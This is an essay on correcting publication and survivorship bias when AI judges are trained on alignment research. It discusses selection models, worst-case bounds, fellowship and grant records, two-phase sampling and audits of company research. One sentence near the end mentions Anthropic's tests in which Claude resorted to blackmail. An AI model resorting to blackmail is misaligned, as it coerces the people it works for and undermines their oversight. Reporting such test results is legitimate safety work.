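A selection model describes both the results and how they come to be visible. The economist James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979. Economists studying wages could see earnings only for people who had chosen to work, and people offered low wages may choose not to.

Applied to research, the simplest version of Heckman's model is

average quality of published work = μ + ρσ × λ(s).

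Here μ is the average quality of all projects, σ is how widely quality varies, and ρ is the correlation between quality and whatever else makes publication likely. λ(s) depends on the share s of projects that a laboratory publishes. If quality follows a bell curve, λ is 0.35 when the laboratory publishes 80% and 1.40 when it publishes 20%.

Suppose two laboratories do equally good research, but one has much stricter lawyers and publishes 20% of its projects, while the other publishes 80%. Reviewers give the stricter laboratory's published work an average of 6.4 out of 10, and the other's an average of 5.35. The difference of 1.05 points equals the difference between their values of λ, 1.40 and 0.35, so ρσ must be 1. Subtracting each laboratory's λ from its average score gives 5, the average quality of all projects at either laboratory.

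This calculation requires a count of all the projects, the assumption of a bell curve, and something that affects publication but not quality, which here is the lawyers. If the stricter laboratory also had better researchers, some of the effect of their skill would be wrongly counted as selection. Google DeepMind's tighter publication rules might work in place of the lawyers, but only if the quality of its research stayed the same when the rules changed. Outsiders would also need to know how many projects it ran. Dominitz and Manski recall that economists were enthusiastic about such models at first but increasingly doubted their assumptions.

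*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) estimates selection from published results alone. One of its methods uses replications. Suppose other teams repeat every published experiment with the same sample size. Without selection, cases where only the original result is statistically significant should be as common as cases where only the repeat is. If there are 30 of the first kind and 3 of the second, significant results were ten times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones.

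Their other method compares precise and imprecise studies of the same question. The imprecise ones should give more scattered results but otherwise follow the same pattern. If small, insignificant estimates are scarce among them, selection has probably removed those estimates. This works only if the true effects don't differ systematically in size between precise and imprecise studies.

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments in economics. Using the replications, they estimated that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to appear as significant ones, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. Comparing studies by precision gave 3.8%. These estimates are rough because there were so few papers, and a ratio of 12 would also fit the replication data. The ratio also reflects the choice of what to replicate, since the replicators picked each paper's most important significant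 finding. That may help explain why it is much higher than the ratio of 3 in the records of survey experiments. After correction, 12 of the 18 results were compatible with no effect, compared with two before. For research on minimum wages, where nobody had run replications, the estimated ratio was about 3.

Both methods estimate only how likely some results are to be published relative to others. If researchers published half as much of everything, the mix of published results would look the same, so these methods can't show how many studies are missing.

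### A check on language models

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied how design choices affect the performance of 92 open language models. They worried that developers are more likely to release a model if it does well, and checked for publication bias in machine learning. Their check deals only with noise in the results that exist, where noisy estimates are more likely to look large and attract attention. It does not cover designs that may never have been trained or reported, which they call "inherently unobservable".

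For each design choice they estimated its effect on about six benchmarks, then used a method called PET-PEESE. In its simpler form, it fits a line

effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

and takes b₀ as the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. The other form uses the square of the standard error. After correction, one popular way of encoding word order was worth 1.5 percentage points and a memory-saving form of attention 3.4 points, with a margin of nearly three points either way. Liu and colleagues concluded that such choices matter modestly compared with a model's size and training data, as they had found before.

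The check is sensible, but it gives little reassurance about missing models. Each point on the line is a benchmark, and all the benchmarks draw on the same released models, whereas in an ordinary review each point is a separate study that might have gone unpublished. If every failed model with a certain design stayed private, that design would look better on all six benchmarks, and the line need not tilt. Andrews and Kasy also warn about straight-line corrections in general. A tilted line can be evidence of selection, but b₀ is usually a biased estimate of the true average effect when selection is present, because selection doesn't produce a straight line.

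### Worst-case bounds

Worst-case bounds avoid guessing how the missing projects turned out. If v is the visible share of all projects and r is the success rate among them, the true rate p must satisfy

v × r ≤ p ≤ v × r + (1 − v).

The lower bound is the success rate if every missing project failed, and the upper bound is the rate if every one succeeded. If 40% of projects are visible and half of those succeed, the true rate lies between 20% and 80%. The range is 60 percentage points wide because 60% of projects are missing.

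William Cochran considered bounds like these for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Charles Manski began reviving them in 1989. They can be almost useless on their own. In one American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. Dominitz and Manski calculate that his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

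A bigger corpus gathered in the same way wouldn't narrow the range, because the same share of projects would be missing. Dominitz and Manski also doubt that current kinds of AI systems will find better assumptions about missing data than people do. That claim is harder to assess, but even a very capable judge would need some evidence about the missing projects.

Weak assumptions can narrow the bounds considerably. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, stresses that researchers needn't choose between an exact answer and no answer. Suppose the target population is student projects. Students have little reason to hide a success, so it is fairly safe to assume that their missing projects succeeded no more often than the visible ones. This assumption lowers the upper limit from 80% to 50%. If their supervisors' records showed that at least a tenth of the missing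 projects had worked, the lower limit would rise from 20% to 26%. The first assumption would be much less safe for a company that keeps its best methods private.

The bounds also limit the selection ratio. In a set of 100 projects with 20 visible successes and 20 visible failures, 60 are missing. If all 60 failed, the corpus has every success and a quarter of the failures, which gives the highest possible ratio, 4. A ratio of 3, as in the survey experiments, would put the true success rate at 25%.

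A range can be enough to make a decision. The project in the earlier example takes six months and is worth 15 months if it succeeds. With a 20% chance of success, funding it loses three months on average, and with an 80% chance it gains six. Someone who looked only at the worst case would refuse. Dominitz and Manski find it more appealing to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is how far a choice falls short of the best one. The largest regret is three months for funding and six for refusing, so this rule favours funding. If the range is 20% to 50%, the largest regret for refusing falls to a month and a half, and the rule favours refusing. The decision therefore depends on the assumption about hidden successes, so whoever makes that assumption should state it.

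### What alignment data could support today

Worst-case bounds are the best place to start, because calculating them requires only the number of missing projects. A funder could calculate them for its grantees now, because it has a list of its grants and can see how many led to anything public. Those bounds wouldn't apply to research inside companies, but a company could let outsiders calculate bounds for its research by publishing how many projects it had started, without describing any of them.

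The next step is to use prior correction to test how much the selection ratio matters. Nobody knows the ratio for alignment, so a single corrected probability would be falsely precise. A developer can instead find the ratio at which a decision would change. Suppose a project is worth funding if its chance of success is above 40%. If a well-calibrated judge gives it 80%, funding remains reasonable unless successes were more than six times as likely as failures to enter the corpus. If the judge gives it 55%, a ratio of about 1.8 would reverse the decision. Several kinds of research have higher ratios than that, so the developer shouldn't rely on the judge in that case.

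Inverse probability weighting suits only the losses that collectors cause themselves. If a collector reads a random tenth of the forum posts that few people voted on, they can safely give each post they read a weight of 10, which is the idea behind two-phase sampling. Weights for projects that nobody wrote up would be guesses.

Capture–recapture could give a rough minimum for the amount of public work that collectors have overlooked, provided it compared two lists made in different ways, such as by searching for keywords and by asking researchers what they had worked on. The estimate would be a minimum because both lists would probably still favour well-known projects.

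Selection models are the least useful for now. Andrews and Kasy's methods need comparable numerical results with standard errors, and preferably replications, while Heckman's needs a record of unpublished projects. Areas of alignment research with many similar experiments, such as tests of detectors for harmful requests, could eventually produce those numerical results, but conceptual work almost certainly couldn't.

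## Sampling projects before their outcomes are known

Every correction for missing work depends on a guess about projects the collector never saw. A collector can avoid much of this guessing by starting from a list made when the projects began. If ten teams register their plans in January and eight fail by June, the list still contains all ten. Medical researchers call a group assembled this way an inception cohort. The records of survey experiments and antidepressant trials were informative for the same reason.

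Survivorship bias can return if collectors later lose track of failures more often than successes. A starting list also includes only the projects its maker selected. For example, a fellowship that admits one applicant in twenty has picked the people and ideas it expected to do well, so its fellows' success rate would be a poor guide to how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Grants and fellowships

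Funders routinely keep a list of projects, but they usually publish only the ones they funded. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), for example, names 21 grantees and gives some of the reasons for choosing them. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, followed up on that round and the one before it at least two years later, mostly through quick web searches. Of 23 grants, 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had gone worse than expected. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The grants also paid for things other than research, such as videos and a community centre in Moscow.

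Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but followed up on some of the grants and found that a few silent grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The fund's success rate was therefore between 48%, if all six unknown grants failed, and 74%, if they all succeeded.

Unfunded proposals are harder to learn from. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which it has named. It could share the 740 or so unfunded proposals with a collector, but many of those projects will never run, so they will have no outcome to trace. A funder could address this by awarding a few grants by lottery. If the institute had drawn ten of its 60 grants at random from the shortlist, the outcomes of those ten would show how shortlisted proposals do in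 general, not just the ones its reviewers liked best.

Fellowships have the same filter. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Mentors' tastes also affect which projects get done, because advisers choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose the projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust".

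Outcomes are fairly easy to trace, at least for publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers nine cohorts. In the eight older ones, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had at least one tracked publication since the programme. In the newest, 12 of 87 did, but those fellows had had only about six months to publish. Publications are recorded by fellow and not by project, so a fellow whose MATS project failed and who then published something else would count as a success.

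MATS also surveyed its alumni, and the results show why a collector shouldn't rely on volunteers. All six respondents from one early cohort said they had published, compared with 14 of the 26 fellows in the tracking data. MATS warns that the survey is skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. But in a later cohort the survey gave the lower figure. Only a third of respondents reported a publication, compared with 63% of fellows in the tracking data, presumably because many of their papers weren't out yet when the survey was sent.

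Research plans may be the most useful MATS records for a research judge. In one cohort, MATS had fellows write plans, which alumni graded, and the median grade was 76 out of 100. A plan contains what people knew before the work began, which is also what a judge of proposals would see. If MATS let a collector match such plans with their outcomes, a judge could learn from both the projects that worked and those that didn't.

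The Anthropic Fellows Program has the same strengths and a narrower range. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. For an earlier set of cohorts, it reported over 80%. The drop may just mean that recent fellows haven't finished writing up. Mentors pitch the projects, which last four months and aim at a public result, so lengthy or theoretical projects are probably never pitched. The pitches would be a better starting list than the published projects because they would also include the ideas that no fellow wanted.

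### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp comes closest to what a collector needs. It is a three-month online programme in which volunteer teams work on projects proposed by their leaders. The organisers post a summary of every project before the teams form, as they did for the tenth edition in early 2025, and later post what came of the projects. An older AI Safety Camp report puts the original proposals of 14 teams beside summaries of what they had done by the end.

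The later summaries include work that would rarely reach a journal. One team in the tenth edition tested an idea about the errors that sparse autoencoders make and got inconclusive results. It also tried another method but got stuck training the model it needed. Another team found small correlations between brain signals and a language model's activity, and said it would need more experiments to check them. These summaries come from the teams themselves, and AI Safety Camp posted them soon after the projects ended, so someone would still have to grade the work and look for later papers.

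Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, shows how much outsiders can find out about participants' work. Arb looked up 101 participants from three earlier camps. It found written work on AI, including forum posts, for 67 of them and a publication for 48. It didn't assess the quality of the work, and some of it may have had nothing to do with the camp.

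The camp also filters projects, because prospective leaders need some research experience and the organisers have to accept their plans. But it accepts speculative and theoretical projects that a company's fellowship might not, and a collector could start using its public lists immediately.

### Conference submissions and preregistered studies

Conferences have much longer lists of projects. ICLR publishes its submissions, including rejected ones, with their reviews and scores. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) studied 36,113 submissions from 2017 to 2025, of which ICLR rejected 24,900, and reports that 71.2% of the rejected papers never appeared again on arXiv or in any other indexed venue.

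That figure seems inconsistent with others in the same study. Huang matched 27,843 submissions to records in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. ICLR accepted only 11,213 papers, so at least 16,630 of the matches must be rejected papers, which is two-thirds of all rejections. Some of these records may just be copies of the original submission, but the share of rejected papers that a collector can trace clearly depends heavily on what counts as a match. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, rejected in 2014. They found 680 (54%), including 427 in other venues. One of the rejected papers later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

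Graders can still read a submission that ICLR rejected, even if the paper never reappears. But researchers submit a paper near the end of a project, after they have decided to write up the results. The survey researchers dropped most of their null results when making that decision. A list of submissions is therefore good for studying how reviewers and readers select papers, but poor for estimating how often projects work.

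Preregistered studies can be sampled before their outcomes are known, because researchers file their plans before they collect data. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* checked 169 studies on the OSF, a public registry, at least four years after registration and found that researchers had shared 104 (61.5%). Researchers most often gave practical reasons for not publishing, such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and then rejections. The OSF makes hidden registrations public after four years, which substantially increased the number of studies that outsiders knew about. But preregistration is uncommon in alignment research, and people who do it are probably more careful than average.

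### A two-phase sample

Grading every project on a long list would take too much time. In a two-phase design, researchers first record something easy to check about every project, such as how well known it is. They then group the projects by that trait and grade a random sample from each group.

Suppose a collector merges several lists and gets 1,000 projects. The collector first needs to remove duplicates, because a project that appears twice has two chances of selection. Duplicates are common. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants to the 2026 cohort had applied before, and Huang counted 280 papers that ICLR rejected one year and accepted in another. The collector then classes 100 projects as prominent and 900 as obscure, and picks 50 from each group at random for grading.

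| Group | Listed | Graded | Judged good | Projects each one stands for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prominent | 100 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Obscure | 900 | 50 | 5 | 18 |

Graders judged 35 of the 100 sampled projects good, but 35% would be far too high an estimate for the list, because half the sample comes from a tenth of the projects. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%.

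The standard error is

√(0.1² × 0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.9² × 0.1 × 0.9/50) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 23%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the obscure projects. Each one stands for 18, so a single mistaken grade moves the estimate by 1.8 points.

The reason to grade 50 prominent and 50 obscure projects is to compare the two groups. A simple random sample of 100 would contain only about ten prominent projects, too few to show much about how they differ from the rest. A judge needs that comparison to learn whether what made a project prominent also made it good. The equal split does give a less precise estimate of the overall rate. Grading 15 prominent projects and 85 obscure ones would reduce the standard error to about 3.2 points for the same amount of work, and even the simple random sample would do slightly better than the equal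 split.

Graders shouldn't see authors' names, votes or citation counts, because a grade influenced by those would partly measure prominence again. They may still recognise a famous paper, so the collector should ask them to say when they do and check whether those grades are higher. Presentation can also reveal prominence, since a prominent project may have a polished paper and an obscure one a page of notes. Having somebody rewrite both as summaries of the same length and format would help.

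### Missing outcomes and disagreeing graders

Suppose the collector can't find out what happened to ten of the 50 obscure projects, and the five good ones are among the other 40. Dropping the ten would raise the estimate for the whole list from 15% to 17%, but this assumes that the lost projects did as well as the ones the collector could trace. If all ten had been good, the overall rate would be 33%. Replacing them with ten projects that are easier to find would make the sample look complete, but the outcomes of the lost projects would still be unknown.

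The collector does better to pick five of the ten at random and try very hard to trace them, for instance by paying the researchers for an hour of their time. If one of the five is good, the collector can estimate that two of the ten were, which puts the overall rate at about 19%. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this approach in 1946 for people who don't answer postal surveys. It works only if nearly all of the chosen five respond. The collector should also record whether each project never started, stopped without an answer, or finished but was never published, since only a finished project can show that an idea failed.

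Estimates of AI Safety Camp's effect on careers can depend heavily on how survey nonrespondents are counted. Of the 24 participants who answered Arb Research's survey, four (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If the camp changed no nonrespondent's direction, the rate would be 1.6%. Arb Research's own tracking put the share of participants who had plausibly changed direction at about 8%.

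Graders will often disagree about the projects that collectors do trace. In the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, two committees assessed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) found that agreement among ICLR's reviewers fell from 56% in 2017 to 39% in 2020, on a scale where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement.

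Even unbiased grading mistakes can inflate a low success rate. Suppose graders fail 10% of good projects and pass 10% of bad ones. If 15% of projects are good, graders will pass 22%, because there are far more bad projects to pass by mistake than good ones to fail. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would reduce this to 17%, provided they work alone and their mistakes are independent.

Discarding disputed projects, as TASTE did to get clear answers, would be a mistake here because the sample would no longer represent the list. The collector can instead record the share of graders who call each project good. If two out of three do, the project counts as two-thirds of a success, and a well-trained judge should give similar projects a probability of about 67%. Separate scores for qualities such as rigour and importance may add less information than they seem to. MATS (2026) found that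 mentors' ratings of fellows on four qualities mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression.

### Work inside companies

The public lists don't cover private research, but a company could take a two-phase sample of its own research and let an outsider check it. *On closed-door AI safety research* proposes audits in which a third party sees all of a company's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic suggests that companies will sometimes agree to similar arrangements.

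Suppose a company starts 200 safety projects in a year. An auditor draws 40 at random, judges that 12 worked, and finds that the company published eight of those 12 and seven of the other 28. The auditor could then report that about 30% of the company's projects work, give or take 7 points, and that successes are about 2.7 times as likely as failures to be published, without describing any project. Outsiders could use that ratio to correct a judge trained on the company's papers.

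The audit would be of little use if managers could leave failures off the list or add a project only once it looked promising. To check for this, an auditor could compare the list with records that are hard to backdate, such as requests for computing time. A company that didn't want an audit could still publish the counts needed for worst-case bounds. It could group them by broad area, because a count of one in a narrow area might reveal what the project was.

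To learn which features go with success, a judge needs descriptions of projects, not just counts. A company could release these after a delay. The great advantage of the OSF's four-year embargo is that disclosure is automatic, so nobody has to decide to reveal an old failure. But four years is a very long time in this field, and a judge might learn little from the description of a method for models that nobody uses any more. One year would probably be a better compromise for most work.

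Short failure reports would also help. Half a page could cover what the team tried, what it expected, what happened and why it stopped. *On closed-door AI safety research* similarly recommends quick research notes because many results don't justify a full paper. Lee would sort failures into three types: the method was flawed, a sound experiment found nothing, or nobody can tell which. Without that distinction, a judge might learn to avoid good ideas that somebody once tried badly.

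Some evidence suggests that models can learn from failures. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues, who improved a language model's predictions of chemical reactions by including failed reactions in its training. Chemical reactions have much clearer outcomes than alignment projects, so this is encouraging but not strong evidence. Lee also proposes having a model predict the results of clinical trials after seeing records of only successes, only failures, both, or both with the causes of failure explained. Lee expects successes alone to make the predictions worse, but reports no results.

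### Reasons to refuse

Some failures are dangerous to describe, such as the failure of a safeguard, and even a description of a failed attack might save an attacker time. Publishing only the number of failures avoids most of this danger, and a trusted auditor can examine the details in private. The company could also train a judge on its full records without releasing them. That judge would be useful to the company, which mainly needs to assess its own proposals, but researchers elsewhere would gain nothing from it.

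Commercial secrecy is harder to get around because safety and capability are often difficult to separate. One commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* thought that companies wouldn't want to publish work on supervising systems smarter than people, because it also helps make models more capable. A 2025 study of self-driving car companies, cited in the post, proposed sharing knowledge essential to safety while keeping competitive design details private. But people at those companies worried that the way a company collected and labelled its data would reveal how it built its models. Delaying disclosure should help, because trade secrets lose value quickly.

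The same post warns that a law requiring companies to publish could lead them to relabel safety projects as capabilities work or do less safety research. There is already a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. From what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for preventing them, and a judge would mostly need to learn about those methods.

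Reports take staff time, and researchers on the OSF gave practical obstacles like this as their main reason for not sharing. If each report took half an hour, reporting on 200 projects a year would take 100 hours, which a large company could easily spare. A volunteer whose project has just collapsed may be less willing to spend the half hour. Funders could pay for that time or make the report a condition of the last instalment. AI agents could also draft the reports from a project's logs, although the researchers would still need to check the reason for stopping. Lee worries more about quality, and warns that many careless reports could be worse than none. A random sample deals with that problem fairly well, because it requires careful reports on a few projects and none on the rest.

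People's reputations need more protection than companies'. Sempere kept nearly all individual grades private because grantees had taken worthwhile risks, a bad review might hurt them, and a quick assessment could easily be wrong. A collector can publish totals, remove names and let researchers correct the account of their own project. In a small field, colleagues will still recognise some projects, so access to the most identifiable records should stay restricted.

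Companies also fear bad publicity. After Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, one reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that the press had punished the only company open enough to report such results. If several companies released the same kinds of counts on the same day, none would stand out for its honesty, but this won't persuade a company that expects its counts to be the worst.

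Publishing failures might also contaminate later training data by teaching models to expect deception from AIs. Alex Turner, who named this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", doubts that researchers' silence would make much difference among the trillions of words that models learn from. Developers can filter such reports out of general training data and still use them to train a judge. Memorised answers are a more immediate problem, so collectors should keep some outcomes secret.

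### Testing whether the correction matters

Sampling projects before their outcomes are known would be unnecessary if a judge trained on prominent research did just as well. A collector can test this by training one judge on prominent research and another on the sampled projects, keeping everything else the same.

Before choosing any training examples, the collector sets aside 200 of the 1,000 listed projects at random. About 80 prominent projects would remain. One judge learns from those 80, and the other from 80 projects drawn at random from everything left. Both judges start from the same language model and read the original proposals, and all outcomes are graded the same way. Eighty examples is very few, so the collector should repeat the training with different random draws to see how much the results vary. If two graders each spend an hour on every project, grading all 360 would take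 720 hours, or about 18 weeks of full-time work for one person.

Calibration is easy to test. Suppose 60% of prominent projects are good but only 15% of all projects are, as in the earlier example. If the judge trained on prominent work has learned its corpus's success rate, its forecasts for the held-out projects will average far more than 15%. With 200 projects, the margin of error on the measured success rate would be only about 5 points, so the gap would be obvious.

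Ranking takes much more data, because the held-out set would contain only about 30 good projects to compare with the bad ones. If both judges ranked the good project above the bad one in around 70% of pairs, the margin of error on the difference between the judges would be roughly 11 points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take a held-out set of about 1,000 projects, as many as the whole list.

The result would be more useful if the collector also trained a third judge on prominent work and divided its odds by an estimated selection ratio. If this judge did as well as the judge trained on the random sample, the bias would have affected mainly the base rate, and developers could easily repair existing judges. If it still ranked projects worse than that judge, it would have learned the wrong features from prominent work, and developers would need records of obscure projects.

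The collector could first try an easier version with ICLR submissions. This would involve training one judge on highly cited papers and another on a random set, then testing how well each predicts reviewers' scores. There would be plenty of data, but the test couldn't detect bias from leaving out projects that never became papers.

To show that the bias is harmless, the judge trained on prominent work would have to forecast the right success rate without correction and rank the held-out projects about as well as the other judge. The collector should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, say 5 points in ranking, and the whole margin of error around the measured difference should fall within that limit. Failing to find a difference among 200 projects wouldn't be enough. The two judges should also do equally well on the obscure projects alone and recommend nearly the same projects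 for funding. Both must rank clearly better than chance, because two judges that had learned nothing would also show no difference.
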